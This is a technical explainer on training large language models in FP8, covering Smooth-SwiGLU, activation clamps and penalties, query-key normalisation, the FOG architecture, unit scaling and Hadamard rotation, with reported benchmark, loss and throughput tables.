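As the last row shows, a spike on one token still makes the rounding coarser for the other tokens in its channel, because each factor covers one channel across all tokens. This usually matters little, since Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden channels per layer and the spike affects only one of them. Block scaling instead groups channels within a token, so the spike affects neighbouring channels of the same token.

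### Undoing the factor

Each channel's scaling factor has to be undone before the w₃ layer adds the channels together, because the channels can't be rescaled separately after that. SmoothQuant has the same constraint. Fishman and colleagues describe step 5 as rescaling after the last linear layer, but their formula puts 1/sᵢ inside the sum, which in practice means multiplying the w₃ weights for channel i by 1/sᵢ. A summary of their paper by Graphcore researchers describes the correction this way, as part of converting w₃ to FP8.

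Some of the range problem therefore moves into the weights. In the example, the software multiplies channel A's weights by 67 and channel B's by 0.022, so two weights that were equal now differ by a factor of about 3,000. If one scaling factor covers the whole matrix and the largest weight belongs to channel A, any channel B weight that was originally less than about a tenth of that weight falls below E4M3's normal range, and any that was less than about 1/150 of it becomes zero.

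Xiao and colleagues control this trade-off with α. Dividing the difference evenly between activations and weights would leave a ratio of about 55 in each, which E4M3 can easily represent. Fishman and colleagues don't discuss such a split. Their successful run suggests that the weight errors were tolerable in Llama 2 7B, but an outlier much larger than 30,000 would increase those errors.

Smoothing also leaves the size of each product unchanged, because it multiplies the weight by the same factor it divides the activation by. It therefore doesn't fix the imprecise addition of products on Hopper chips.

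After training, the factors can be merged into the weights by replacing w₁ᵢ with Q(sᵢw₁ᵢ) and w₃ᵢ with Q(sᵢ⁻¹w₃ᵢ), and the model then runs with no extra operations. The factor sᵢ has to go into w₁ because the output is proportional to x·w₁, while scaling w₂ would also change the gate. Merging requires fixed factors, which have to come from sample data. Smooth-SwiGLU is then essentially SmoothQuant with α = 1, and it likewise depends on the samples being representative.

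### The Llama 2 7B run

Fishman and colleagues tested the method on the same Llama 2 7B set-up that had diverged in ordinary FP8. Training continued past the point where the ordinary run had failed, and the loss kept following the BF16 baseline. The first version of their paper, from September 2024, showed the loss curve only to a little over 300 billion tokens. The version published at ICLR 2025 reports the full run of 2 trillion tokens, which took 15 days.

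The September 2024 version compares the scores of the two models as follows.

| Test | BF16 | FP8 with Smooth-SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 61.98% | 61.73% |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 68.30% | 68.03% |
| Winogrande, accuracy | 64.25% | 64.40% |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 37.37% | 37.20% |
| WikiText, perplexity | 5.59 | 5.56 |
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 5.75 | 5.89 |

These differences are too small to mean much. The largest gap in accuracy here is 0.27 percentage points, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of such scores, for 1.5-billion-parameter models, at 0.5 points on HellaSwag, 0.7 on LAMBADA and 1.4 on Winogrande.

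The FP8 model also differed from the baseline in how it stored the optimiser state. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, which developers normally store in FP32. Fishman and colleagues stored both in FP8. In tests on a 100-million-parameter Llama model over 20 billion tokens, the only combination of formats that matched the baseline was E4M3 for the gradient average and E5M2 for the squared-gradient average. AdamW divides by the square root of the squared-gradient average, so the smallest values of that average have the most influence on the updates, and E4M3 lacks the range to preserve them.

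In a memory test, storing both of the optimiser's averages in FP8 and the master weights in FP16 cut memory use by about 30%, from 63 to 44 gigabytes per processor. Smooth-SwiGLU alone saves no memory. Because the FP8 optimiser added errors of its own, the run's success with both is slightly stronger evidence for Smooth-SwiGLU than success with smoothing alone would have been.

Fishman and colleagues do not report a comparison with dynamic scaling. Smooth-SwiGLU uses up-to-date scaling factors and gives each channel its own, and either change could have prevented the divergence. Testing whether per-channel factors are necessary would require repeating the run with one dynamic factor for the input to w₃ and delayed scaling elsewhere.

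### What it costs in speed

Fishman and colleagues measured training throughput for Llama 2 7B on eight Gaudi2 processors, and again on eight NVIDIA A6000 Ada graphics cards.

| Configuration | Outcome in long training | Gaudi2, samples per second | Gain over BF16 | A6000 Ada, samples per second | Gain over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | stable | 12.65 | – | 3.22 | – |
| FP8, with w₃ in BF16 | stable | 16.07 | 27.0% | 4.11 | 27.6% |
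| FP8 with Smooth-SwiGLU | stable | 16.89 | 33.5% | 4.32 | 34.2% |
| Ordinary FP8 | diverges | 17.34 | 37.1% | 4.43 | 37.6% |

The training results come from runs on Gaudi2, and the A6000 was used only to measure speed. The speedups are nearly the same on both chips, so they don't depend on anything specific to Intel's hardware.

Finding the maxima and rescaling the channels makes training about 2.6% slower than ordinary FP8. Fishman and colleagues call their implementation unoptimised, so better code could reduce the slowdown. Smooth-SwiGLU is still 5% faster than the simplest fix, which leaves w₃ in BF16. That would save roughly 18 hours in a 15-day run.

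That is worthwhile in a large run, but it is a modest benefit for extra code in a part of the network where bugs are hard to notice. Liang and colleagues argue that returning sensitive components to BF16 or FP32 largely removes FP8's efficiency gain, but in these measurements the fallback for w₃ alone kept almost three quarters of that gain. Their objection applies better to recipes that exempt many components from FP8.

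Hernández-Cano and colleagues independently measured training throughput with Smooth-SwiGLU on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips. With attention in BF16, Smooth-SwiGLU sped up an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 9,105 to 12,228 tokens per second per GPU, a gain of 34.3%. The gain was only 18.1% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, because matrix multiplication takes up a smaller share of the time in small models.

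The gain also shrinks with longer contexts, because the work of comparing tokens in attention stays in BF16 and grows with the square of the context length. *Towards Fully FP8 LLM Training at Scale*, a conference poster by Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues, reports speeds of 1.39 times that of BF16 at 4,096 tokens of context, 1.34 times at 8,192 and 1.31 times at 16,384. The paper reports a smaller gain of 34.3% at 4,096 tokens, so the two measurements probably differ in set-up, but the downward trend should still hold.

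### A puzzling benefit in BF16

Fishman and colleagues also tested Smooth-SwiGLU in training done entirely in BF16, where it shouldn't be needed. They trained a 700-million-parameter Llama model with and without smoothing, at the standard peak learning rate of 0.00025 and at three and six times that rate. With Smooth-SwiGLU, the loss curves were smoother and the final loss was lower, especially at the higher learning rates.

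This is hard to explain. Multiplying a channel by sᵢ and then dividing by sᵢ changes nothing in exact arithmetic, and BF16 rounds each value by less than half a percent, so the method should leave BF16 training almost unchanged.

One possible explanation is that the implementation alters the gradients. If it calculates the update to w₃ from the rescaled activations without fully correcting for the scaling factor, it would weaken the updates from channels that had just spiked. This would act like gradient clipping, which tends to help most at high learning rates. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the difference, since the figures appear to show one run per setting. Either way, the result is not good evidence that SwiGLU outliers harm BF16 training. If the implementation does alter the gradients, this may also have made the FP8 run more stable, and a team that wrote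 its own exact version might not get the same benefit.

### Failure with FP8 attention

Smooth-SwiGLU protects one tensor, the input to w₃. The successful run kept the attention multiplications in higher precision.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested training without that protection. They trained Llama 3 models of 390 million and 1.5 billion parameters with Smooth-SwiGLU, running both the linear layers and the attention multiplications in FP8. They used delayed scaling with a history of 1,024 steps and no safety margin. Both models diverged before 20 billion tokens, at most a tenth of the number of tokens at which ordinary FP8 had failed in Llama 2 7B.

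This failure is not specific to Smooth-SwiGLU, since all the existing architectures in the comparison diverged under the same conditions, including two that normalise queries and keys. It shows that FP8 training can also break outside SwiGLU, so fixing SwiGLU doesn't make the rest of the network safe. As Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out, a model with Smooth-SwiGLU therefore can't gain the extra speed of FP8 attention.

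The same trick could in principle work inside attention, but it may be less effective there because queries and keys are both activations, and both can contain outliers. The score for a pair of tokens is the sum, over channels, of the query times the key, so the software could multiply a channel of the queries by a factor and divide the same channel of the keys by it. Smoothing the queries this way could make the keys harder to convert to FP8, whereas the weights in w₃ start out with few outliers and can absorb some of the range.

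### Use since 2024

Evidence from other groups is limited. In 2025, Hernández-Cano and colleagues described Smooth-SwiGLU as the only proposal they knew of that had made FP8 work at scale in a dense model (one without a mixture of experts). They used a different architecture for their own long runs and included Smooth-SwiGLU only in comparisons of speed and of stability with FP8 attention. The full-length evidence still comes from one team training one 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset. The largest FP8 runs, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-1T, used block scaling instead.

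The method has also appeared in 4-bit research. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 Training* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2025) simulated thousands of combinations of techniques. Its language models include Llama variants with 9 million to 1 billion parameters labelled "SSWIG", apparently short for Smooth-SwiGLU. The paper uses the method but does not count as a replication, since the models are small and the simulated format has far less range than FP8.

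The later paper *PowLU* (2026) replaces SwiGLU instead of rescaling its output. Its activation function matches SwiGLU for inputs of zero or below but produces fewer outliers above zero, which leaves fewer spikes for the FP8 conversion to handle. In the paper's experiments, PowLU performed competitively with both SwiGLU and a clipped version of it. Unlike Smooth-SwiGLU, PowLU changes what the network computes, so a developer has to check that the model still learns as well as it did with SwiGLU.

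## Can a model be trained without producing outliers?

Smooth-SwiGLU and finer scaling factors limit the damage from converting outliers to FP8, but they still let the network produce them. Developers have also tried to prevent outliers by capping the values inside SwiGLU, adding a term to the training loss that penalizes large activations, or redesigning the network so that large values are less likely to build up. All three approaches have produced models whose activations stay small. It is less clear how much each one helps FP8 training, because many of the runs changed several things at once and some developers were trying to fix loss spikes rather than improve FP8 training.

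### Capping the values inside SwiGLU

SwiGLU multiplies two projections, so clamping both limits the output. Several developers credit this technique to gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. DeepSeek used it throughout the training of both V4 models, clamping x·w₁ to the range from −10 to 10 and capping the gated projection, (x·w₂)σ(x·w₂), at 10. The gated projection needs no lower limit because it never falls below about −0.28. No output can therefore exceed 100 in magnitude, whereas an aligned channel with weight vectors of length 1 could reach 4,096 in Llama 2 7B.

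A known limit simplifies FP8 scaling. A fixed scaling factor of 4.48 would map 100 to the largest E4M3 value, so the software would not need to measure the input to the w₃ layer or rely on a record of past maxima. Values down to about 0.0035 would keep normal precision. However, the clamp does not limit what w₃ writes into the residual stream.

The clamp also changes how the weights learn, because its derivative is zero beyond the limit. A token that pushes x·w₁ past 10 contributes nothing to the update of w₁, and the same is true of the gated projection and w₂. In an aligned channel, both projections pass the limit on the same tokens, so the tokens that cause spikes stop affecting either vector. That should remove one reason for the weights to grow longer and more parallel, but it also means that these tokens cannot correct the weights when a spike is harmful.

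DeepSeek's two V4 runs are the largest test of the clamp. One model has 284 billion parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, and the other has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion. DeepSeek reports that the clamp eliminated outliers without reducing performance. However, the V4 models also had normalised queries and keys, a new form of residual connection and a different optimiser from V3. After a loss spike, DeepSeek also temporarily used older parameters to choose experts, which slowed training by about 20% during those periods. The success of the runs therefore can't be attributed to the clamp alone.

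*InfiX-V1* (2026), a report from InfiX AI, describes adding a clamp partway through training. The model has 209 billion parameters, uses 14 billion of them per token, and trained on 13.36 trillion tokens, mostly in BF16. Loss spikes coincided with outliers in the last layer's shared expert, which processes every token, and in the routed experts of the last three layers. In these experts, 99% of activations stayed below 10. The engineers clamped both projections at 16 in the affected experts only, which left nearly all values unchanged. The loss rose briefly, then fell quickly and eventually dropped below that of the run without the clamp.

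The brief rise suggests that the model relied on some of its largest values, which fits the earlier finding that Llama 2 7B stops working when its huge activations are set to zero. The result also shows that outliers can disturb training even in BF16, which has enough range to represent them. A more stable loss after clamping is therefore not by itself evidence about FP8.

Yandex, by contrast, tried the gpt-oss clamp on its 80-billion-parameter model and dropped it because benchmark scores fell. Its engineers note that the clamp's zero derivative blocks part of the gradient to the input projections. InfiX may have avoided this problem by clamping only a few experts, but DeepSeek clamped SwiGLU in both of its models and reported no degradation, so how much of the model is clamped doesn't fully explain the different results. The threshold, the model's width and the stage of training at which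 the clamp begins could all matter.

### A penalty on large activations

A penalty leaves the network's computation unchanged and makes large values costly during training. TWEO, which Liang and colleagues based on their view that trained weights produce outliers whatever the input, adds this term to the loss:

L_total = L_task + λ · mean[(|A| / τ)⁴]

A stands for the residual stream values at the end of each block, and the mean runs over all blocks, tokens and channels. By default, Liang and colleagues set the target size τ to 3 and λ to 0.01, and they sometimes lowered λ during training.

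| Activation | Size relative to τ | Charge before averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5τ | 0.0625 |
| 3 | τ | 1 |
| 30 | 10τ | 10,000 |
| 32,889 | about 11,000τ | about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

A fourth-power penalty on activations has a gradient proportional to the cube of each value, so it pushes down an activation of 30 a thousand times as hard as one of 3. A clamp has the opposite effect, because its derivative is zero for values beyond the limit and no gradient passes back through it to reduce them.

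Averaging makes the penalty gentler than it appears from the table. Suppose one token in a sequence of 1,024 holds a single value of 30 in every block, and each token has 1,600 channels, as in GPT-2 XL. After averaging and multiplying by 0.01, this value adds only about 0.00006 to a loss of around 2.5. A value of 300 would add 0.6. The penalty barely discourages an occasional 30 but strongly discourages an occasional 300. The peaks in the language models fell to 20 or less, which suggests that large values were mostly unnecessary in these models.

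The penalty's mean fourth power is the numerator of the kurtosis formula, but the penalty lacks the denominator that cancels out the vector's overall size. A model could therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the whole residual stream uniformly. This would hardly hurt GPT-2, which normalises the stream before each layer, and it would not help FP8, where the ratio between large and small values matters. A lower peak is therefore weak evidence by itself that the outliers have shrunk relative to other values.

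Converting the trained models to INT8 gives better evidence, because the INT8 scaling factor removes any difference in the overall size of the values. Liang and colleagues used one fixed factor per tensor for both weights and activations. The perplexity of an ordinary GPT-2 XL rose from 13.84 to 1,873, while that of the model trained with TWEO rose from 12.39 to 13.09. The penalty had therefore shrunk the outliers relative to the other values as well as in absolute terms.

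TWEO also appears to do little harm to what models learn. In five vision transformers, it changed accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### TWEO in FP8 training

Liang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They ran every linear layer in FP8, including the output head, which most FP8 recipes keep in BF16.

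| Parameters | BF16, no penalty | FP8, no penalty | BF16 with TWEO | FP8 with TWEO | Peak with TWEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 20.04 | 169.81 | 18.68 | 19.26 | 17 |
| 350 million | 16.77 | 127.34 | 15.18 | 15.64 | 19 |
| 774 million | 14.78 | 178.66 | 13.79 | 13.89 | 18 |
| 1.6 billion (GPT-2 XL) | 13.84 | 93.28 | 12.39 | 12.58 | 19 |
| 3 billion | – | 76.85 | – | 12.24 | 18 |
| 7 billion | – | 67.12 | – | 12.02 | 20 |

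The middle four columns are perplexities. In GPT-2 XL, the largest activation fell from 32,889 to 19, and perplexity was 12.58 in FP8 against 12.39 in BF16. Liang and colleagues also report 36% higher training throughput in FP8 than in BF16.

The fairest way to measure the effect of FP8 is to compare the FP8 and BF16 runs that used TWEO at each model size. In that comparison, FP8 raised perplexity by 0.7% to 3.1%. Comparing the FP8 run with the ordinary BF16 baseline makes FP8 look better than BF16, because that baseline lacks the TWEO penalty, which lowered perplexity in BF16 too. A note to the results also appears to mark the 350-million and 774-million BF16 baselines as runs that collapsed and were scored from their best earlier checkpoints, which would make them weak baselines.

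The ordinary FP8 runs failed under conditions that Liang and colleagues chose to be fragile. They used delayed scaling with one factor per tensor and a history of 16 steps, where Transformer Engine's default is 1,024. If a tensor had a 1% chance of spiking at each step, a 16-step history would contain an earlier spike only about 15% of the time, so most spikes would be clipped, while a 1,024-step history would almost always contain one. The baseline's collapse therefore shows that TWEO can protect a very simple scaling scheme, but it gives little evidence about whether models need TWEO when they use dynamic or block scaling.

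The paper's text and results table report different perplexities. For the baselines, the text gives 193.2 for GPT-2 XL and 183.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model, while the table gives 93.28 and 67.12. The baselines failed badly under either set of figures. For GPT-2 XL with TWEO, the text gives 13.01 and the table gives 12.58. This discrepancy matters more, because 13.01 would put FP8's perplexity 5% above that of the corresponding BF16 run instead of 1.5%. There is no BF16 run at 7 billion parameters, so the result shows that FP8 training completed but not how much quality it lost.

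GPT-2 uses GELU, so these experiments did not test the SwiGLU spikes that made FP8 training of Llama 2 7B diverge. *ZGCM-1* (2026), by the ZGCM Team, provides a closer comparison. Its 7.39-billion-parameter model uses SwiGLU and has the same number of blocks, channels and hidden channels as Llama 2 7B. The team trained it with the same FP8 formats and delayed scaling that Fishman and colleagues used in the run that diverged. With TWEO, the model completed 4.19 trillion tokens of general pretraining, about 20 times as many as the earlier run had reached when it diverged.

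This is the best evidence that a penalty can help a SwiGLU model through a long FP8 run. The team concludes that delayed scaling and TWEO together prevent divergence. But the model also normalised its queries and keys, applied learned gates to most attention outputs and was trained with Muon instead of AdamW, and any of these could have contributed. TWEO also acts on the residual stream, not directly on the input to w₃, where the Llama run failed. The team attributes a speed-up of about 1.5 times to its FP8 set-up, but that estimate includes the surrounding systems work as well as the number format.

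### A penalty on the experts' outputs

The penalty that Yandex used to stabilise its mixture-of-experts model acts on the output of the experts before it joins the residual stream. For a token with output values x₁ to x_N, it computes

z = log(e^x₁ + e^x₂ + … + e^x_N)

and charges z². Yandex averages the charge over tokens and layers, multiplies it by a small constant and adds it to the loss.

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials, z, is close to the largest value when one value dominates. If all 2,048 channels in Yandex's model are zero, z is 7.6 and the penalty, z², is 58. Raising one channel to 30 increases the penalty to 900, but lowering one to −30 leaves it at 58. The penalty therefore restrains large positive outliers directly and large negative ones only through the weights they share, whereas TWEO treats both signs alike.

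Yandex saw no drop in benchmark scores and no slowdown from the penalty. One alternative, learned rescaling after normalisation combined with a new form of residual connection, also stabilised activations without lowering scores, but it made training about 5% slower. Yandex used the penalty to train the full 80-billion-parameter model on 17.5 trillion tokens in the main stage of training, a longer test than TWEO has had. But Yandex introduced the penalty to prevent a loss spike, and its experiments do not compare FP8 training with and without it.

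### Normalising queries and keys

Neither a SwiGLU clamp nor a penalty on block outputs directly limits the queries and keys in attention, so these need a separate safeguard. Query-key normalisation divides each head's query and key vectors by their root mean square before taking their dot product. In a head with 128 channels, no normalised entry can exceed √128, or about 11.3, so an out-of-date scaling factor can do little damage. Scaling up a query or key also no longer changes the attention scores, so training is less likely to produce large values in the layer that computes the queries and keys.

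This fits the Ling Team's experience with Ling 2.0, where query-key normalisation reduced conversion errors throughout the network. DeepSeek applies the same normalisation in V4 and says it keeps attention scores from exploding. DeepSeek could therefore leave out QK-Clip, which developers use with Muon for the same purpose.

The bound of 11.3 holds only if the learned gains don't enlarge the values again. The gains did enlarge them in the early FP8 attention runs of Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who then replaced the gains with a small fixed increase in the attention scores. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, scores could then range from −16 to 16. This range is wide enough for a head to ignore nearly all the tokens in a 4,096-token sequence, which requires a gap of about 13 between scores.

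DeepSeek-V4 also gives each attention head a simpler way to add nothing. Each head has a learned parameter that contributes to the softmax denominator, so its attention weights on real tokens can sum to nearly zero. An idle head can get the large number it needs from this parameter instead of from a token's activations. This addresses the cause of outliers that Bondarenko and colleagues proposed, but DeepSeek doesn't report a test of its effect on outliers.

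### FOG

Hernández-Cano and colleagues redesigned the whole transformer block so that attention could run in FP8 along with the linear layers. They call the result FOG, for "fast and outlier-guarded". It differs from a Llama-style model in several ways:

- FOG normalises each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and does not normalise the layer's input.
- It replaces SwiGLU with GELU or xIELU, which use one projection instead of two.
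- It normalises queries and keys with fixed gains, or passes them through tanh, which keeps every value between −1 and 1.
- It rescales the input to the first block so that activations start with a variance of 1.

FOG's layers read the residual stream without normalising it first, so an outlier in the stream would reach the FP8 conversion at full size. FOG therefore depends on keeping outliers out of the stream, and normalising each layer's output helps do this. The gains on these normalisations start at 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 blocks and 4,096 channels, no layer can add more than about 11 to any channel at the start of training. Training can later raise the gains, and the limit rises with them.

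The design came from a series of repairs to OP, an architecture with no normalisation before its layers, which He and colleagues had used to reduce outliers. With attention in FP8, OP was the first to diverge. Freezing the query and key gains produced a second version, which diverged when its learning rate began to fall. Normalising the layer outputs produced a third version, FOG-opt, which trained to the end. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tried reducing weight decay along with the learning rate, but the second version still diverged, and FOG-opt converged with or without the change.

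The ablation shows that both repairs mattered in this architecture, but not whether other models need to replace SwiGLU. OLMo 2 normalises its layer outputs, queries and keys, yet it diverged early with FP8 attention. It uses SwiGLU and learned query and key gains, and either could have been responsible. Training OLMo 2 with frozen gains would have separated their effects.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues built three versions of FOG and compared them with a Llama 3 model of the same size. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks for 1.5-billion-parameter models, with an estimated error of 0.3 points. The speed gains are for 8-billion-parameter models, relative to Llama 3 in BF16.

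| Model | Activation function | Query-key safeguard | Average score | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, BF16 | SwiGLU | none | 46.1 | – |
| FOG-max, FP8 | xIELU | RMSNorm | 47.1 | 35.5% |
| FOG-opt, FP8 | GELU | RMSNorm | 46.0 | 36.3% |
| FOG-flash, FP8 | GELU | tanh | 44.9 | 40.2% |

The fastest version scored 1.2 points below the baseline, well outside the estimated error, while the other two matched or exceeded it. FOG's speed gains look less impressive beside Smooth-SwiGLU's 34.3%, achieved with attention in BF16. FOG-max was only about 1% faster than Smooth-SwiGLU, and FOG-flash about 4% faster. At 1.5 billion parameters, Smooth-SwiGLU was slightly faster than all three FOG versions. FOG's advantage should grow with longer contexts, where attention accounts for more of the computation.

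All the FOG runs used delayed scaling with no safety margin, so the architecture worked without scaling methods that add more overhead. The output head remained in BF16. The longest run trained the 1.5-billion-parameter FOG-max on 420 billion tokens, but the 8-billion-parameter models trained on only 20 billion. The learning rate decayed only in runs shorter than the FOG-max run, on models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. These runs therefore don't test the design in long training of a large model.

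### Unit scaling

Narayan and colleagues set out to remove changing scaling factors. If weights, activations and gradients all have a variance of about 1, most of them fit the FP8 range without first being measured. Their method initializes the weights with a variance of 1 and multiplies the output of each linear layer by a constant, 1 divided by the square root of the number of input channels. It clips any value above the FP8 maximum before conversion.

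Attention breaks this scheme unless something corrects for it. If the scores and values are random and independent, the variance of the k-th token's output is about e/k, because the head averages over more values for later tokens. At position 4,096, the typical output would be about 0.026, close to the point where E4M3 starts to lose precision. Real text repeats words, so the values are correlated and the outputs shrink more slowly. Taking the square root of the attention weights fixed the problem in a simulation but made outputs grow with position in training. Narayan and colleagues instead normalised the output of each layer, as FOG does.

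They also changed how layers add to the residual stream:

x ← √(1 − r) · x + √r · f(x)

Here f(x) is the normalised output of a layer, and r was 0.3 in every model except the largest, where it was 0.2. If the two parts are independent, the variance stays at 1. The formula also shrinks old values. With r = 0.3, a number in the stream keeps 84% of its size after one addition and about 17% after ten, unless later layers renew it.

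This fading could explain why the inputs to attention and feed-forward layers had no outliers in the unit-scaled models but had them in ordinary models at every size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, normalisation limits each layer's output to 64 if the learned gains stay at 1. Under that limit, the stream could not settle above about 215, less than half of E4M3's maximum, even if every layer wrote its largest possible value into the same channel. But Narayan and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, and they point out that ordinary models normalise the stream before using it.

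Their results show a small price for the fixed factors. The table gives the final training loss.

| Parameters | Tokens | Ordinary, BF16 | Ordinary, FP8 | Unit-scaled, BF16 | Unit-scaled, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | 31.5 billion | 2.590 | 2.588 | 2.580 | 2.590 |
| 3.0 billion | 62.9 billion | 2.399 | 2.400 | 2.381 | 2.390 |
| 7.3 billion | 140 billion | 2.228 | 2.231 | 2.216 | 2.226 |
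| 13.6 billion | 260 billion | 2.112 | 2.211 (failed) | 2.108 | 2.119 |

At the three smaller sizes, FP8 changed the loss of an ordinary model by about 0.1% or less, but raised the loss of a unit-scaled model by about 0.4%. The unit-scaled FP8 models still matched the ordinary BF16 models, because unit scaling was slightly better in BF16. Unit scaling helped most at 13.6 billion parameters, where the ordinary FP8 model failed.

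Underflow probably causes part of the gap between FP8 and BF16. In small four-layer models, up to 30% of the values entering the second feed-forward projection became zero with GELU, compared with 0.04% with ReLU. GELU returns small negative numbers for many negative inputs, and a fixed scale factor does not enlarge them. Using ReLU roughly halved that gap, but Narayan and colleagues kept GELU because it gave a lower final loss.

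Training with unit scaling was 25–33% faster than in BF16 and 1–6% faster than with Transformer Engine. Developers can also tune the learning rate on a model with 256 channels and use a formula to transfer it to one with 5,120. Unit scaling requires changing the initial weights, the learning rates and the residual additions, so it suits a new model much better than one already in training.

### Cost and scale

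| Method | What it changes | Reported cost | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU clamp | Caps two projections | None in two model families, lower benchmark scores in one test | 1.6 trillion parameters, 33 trillion tokens |
| TWEO | Adds a loss term | Little or none | 7.4 billion parameters, 4.2 trillion tokens in FP8 |
| Penalty on experts' outputs | Adds a loss term | None observed | 80 billion parameters, 17.5 trillion tokens |
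| Query-key normalisation | Rescales two attention inputs | Extra normalisation | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens in FP8 with block scaling |
| FOG | Activation function, normalisation and attention | 1.2 benchmark points in the fastest version | 1.5 billion parameters for 420 billion tokens, or 8 billion for 20 billion |
| Unit scaling | Initial weights, normalisation, residual additions and learning rates | Loss about 0.4–0.5% above its own BF16 version | 13.6 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens |

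The methods that require the smallest changes have been used in the largest training runs, partly because a developer can add a clamp or a penalty after a problem appears. But a method's effect is hardest to isolate in those runs, because their developers combined several safeguards. The comparisons for FOG and unit scaling are better controlled, but they use models much smaller than current large models.

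For a SwiGLU model with simple scaling, the most relevant evidence is for ZGCM's combination of a penalty and query-key normalisation. The two safeguards act on different parts of the network, so using both is reasonable. A more decisive experiment, which none of these studies ran, would repeat the Llama 2 7B run that diverged, keeping the same delayed scaling and adding only a clamp or TWEO.

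## How does a Hadamard rotation spread an outlier?

Hadamard rotation changes the numbers just before the software converts them to low precision, whereas clamps, penalties and new architectures change the network so that it produces fewer outliers. The rotation replaces each group of values with the same number of weighted sums of those values, so a single large value contributes a moderate amount to every sum. The software rotates both inputs of a matrix multiplication, and the two rotations cancel in the product. *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers* (2023) describes an early use of Hadamard rotation in training.

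### The matrix and the algebra

All the entries of a Hadamard matrix are plus or minus the same number, and its rows are perpendicular to each other. The usual construction starts from H₁ = [1] and doubles the size at each step:

H₂ₙ = (1/√2) [Hₙ, Hₙ; Hₙ, −Hₙ]

The semicolon separates the upper half of the matrix from the lower half. Two steps give

H₄ = ½ [1, 1, 1, 1; 1, −1, 1, −1; 1, 1, −1, −1; 1, −1, −1, 1]

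Every entry of the d × d matrix is 1/√d or −1/√d. Each row has length 1, so HHᵀ = I, the identity matrix.

Suppose A has k columns and B has k rows, so that the product AB sums over a shared dimension of length k. Rotating both matrices along that dimension gives

(AH)(HᵀB) = A(HHᵀ)B = AB

In exact arithmetic, (AH)(HᵀB) equals AB. The rotation matters only because the software rounds AH and HᵀB instead of A and B.

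If a vector of d entries holds one outlier v and zeros elsewhere, every rotated entry has magnitude |v|/√d. With 16 entries, an outlier of 30,000 becomes sixteen values of magnitude 7,500, and the kurtosis falls from 16 to the minimum of 1.

### A four-entry example

Take a uniform 4-bit integer grid with levels from −7 to 7 and the vector (6, 2, −2, 2). Multiplying the vector by H₄ gives (4, 0, 4, 4).

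| Step | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Values to convert | 6, 2, −2, 2 | 4, 0, 4, 4 |
| Scaled so that the largest is 7 | 7, 2.33, −2.33, 2.33 | 7, 0, 7, 7 |
| Rounded to the grid | 7, 2, −2, 2 | 7, 0, 7, 7 |
| Scaled back | 6, 1.71, −1.71, 1.71 | 4, 0, 4, 4 |
| Rotated back | – | 6, 2, −2, 2 |

Without rotation, each 2 is rounded to 1.71, an error of 14%, whereas the rotated values all fall exactly on the grid. In training, the last step, undoing the rotation, happens inside the matrix product because the other operand carries the opposite rotation.

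This example uses numbers chosen to come out evenly. If the last entry is 1 instead of 2, the rotated vector is (3.5, 0.5, 4.5, 3.5), which the grid can't hold exactly, and the total squared error is 0.184 with or without rotation. Rotation does move some of the error onto the 6, which comes back as 5.79 instead of exactly 6.

Rotation can help more when vectors are longer and outliers are larger. The spacing of a uniform grid is proportional to the largest value it has to hold, and rotating a vector of d entries can shrink that value by a factor of up to √d, which is 2 for four entries, 4 for sixteen and 64 for 4,096.

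### Random sign flips

Rotation can also create an outlier. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has none, but it matches the first row of H₄ and rotates to (2, 0, 0, 0). Sixteen equal values would become a single entry four times as large. Trained tensors contain regular patterns, and some may align with a row of the matrix.

The standard remedy is the random Hadamard transform, which flips the sign of each entry at random before rotating. If S is a diagonal matrix of random signs, then SS = I, so the flips cancel as the rotations do, and (ASH)(HᵀSB) = AB. The sixteen equal values now collapse into one entry only if the signs match one of the 16 rows of H or its negative, which happens for 32 of the 65,536 possible sign patterns, or 1 in 2,048.

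*Training LLMs with MXFP4* (Tseng, Yu and Park, 2025) cites a general bound on the size of the rotated entries. If r is the root mean square of the original values, the chance that a given rotated entry exceeds t times r is at most 2e^(−t²/2). For t = 5, that is about 1 in 130,000. In a block of 256 values, a lone outlier is 16 times r before rotation, so rotation almost certainly makes the largest value much smaller.

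Tseng and colleagues needed this bound because they use stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random so that the average result is correct. The results are right on average but noisy. For two vectors of length b, they show that the variance of the rounded dot product grows at most in proportion to

- b · max|A| · max|B| without rotation;
- log(2b/ε) · ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ with rotation, with probability at least (1 − ε)².

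If one outlier dominates each vector, the length ‖A‖ is about max|A|, and rotation replaces the factor b in the bound with a logarithm. If all the entries have the same magnitude, ‖A‖‖B‖ equals b · max|A| · max|B|, and rotation makes the bound larger by the logarithmic factor. The theorem's bound therefore improves with rotation only for vectors that contain outliers.

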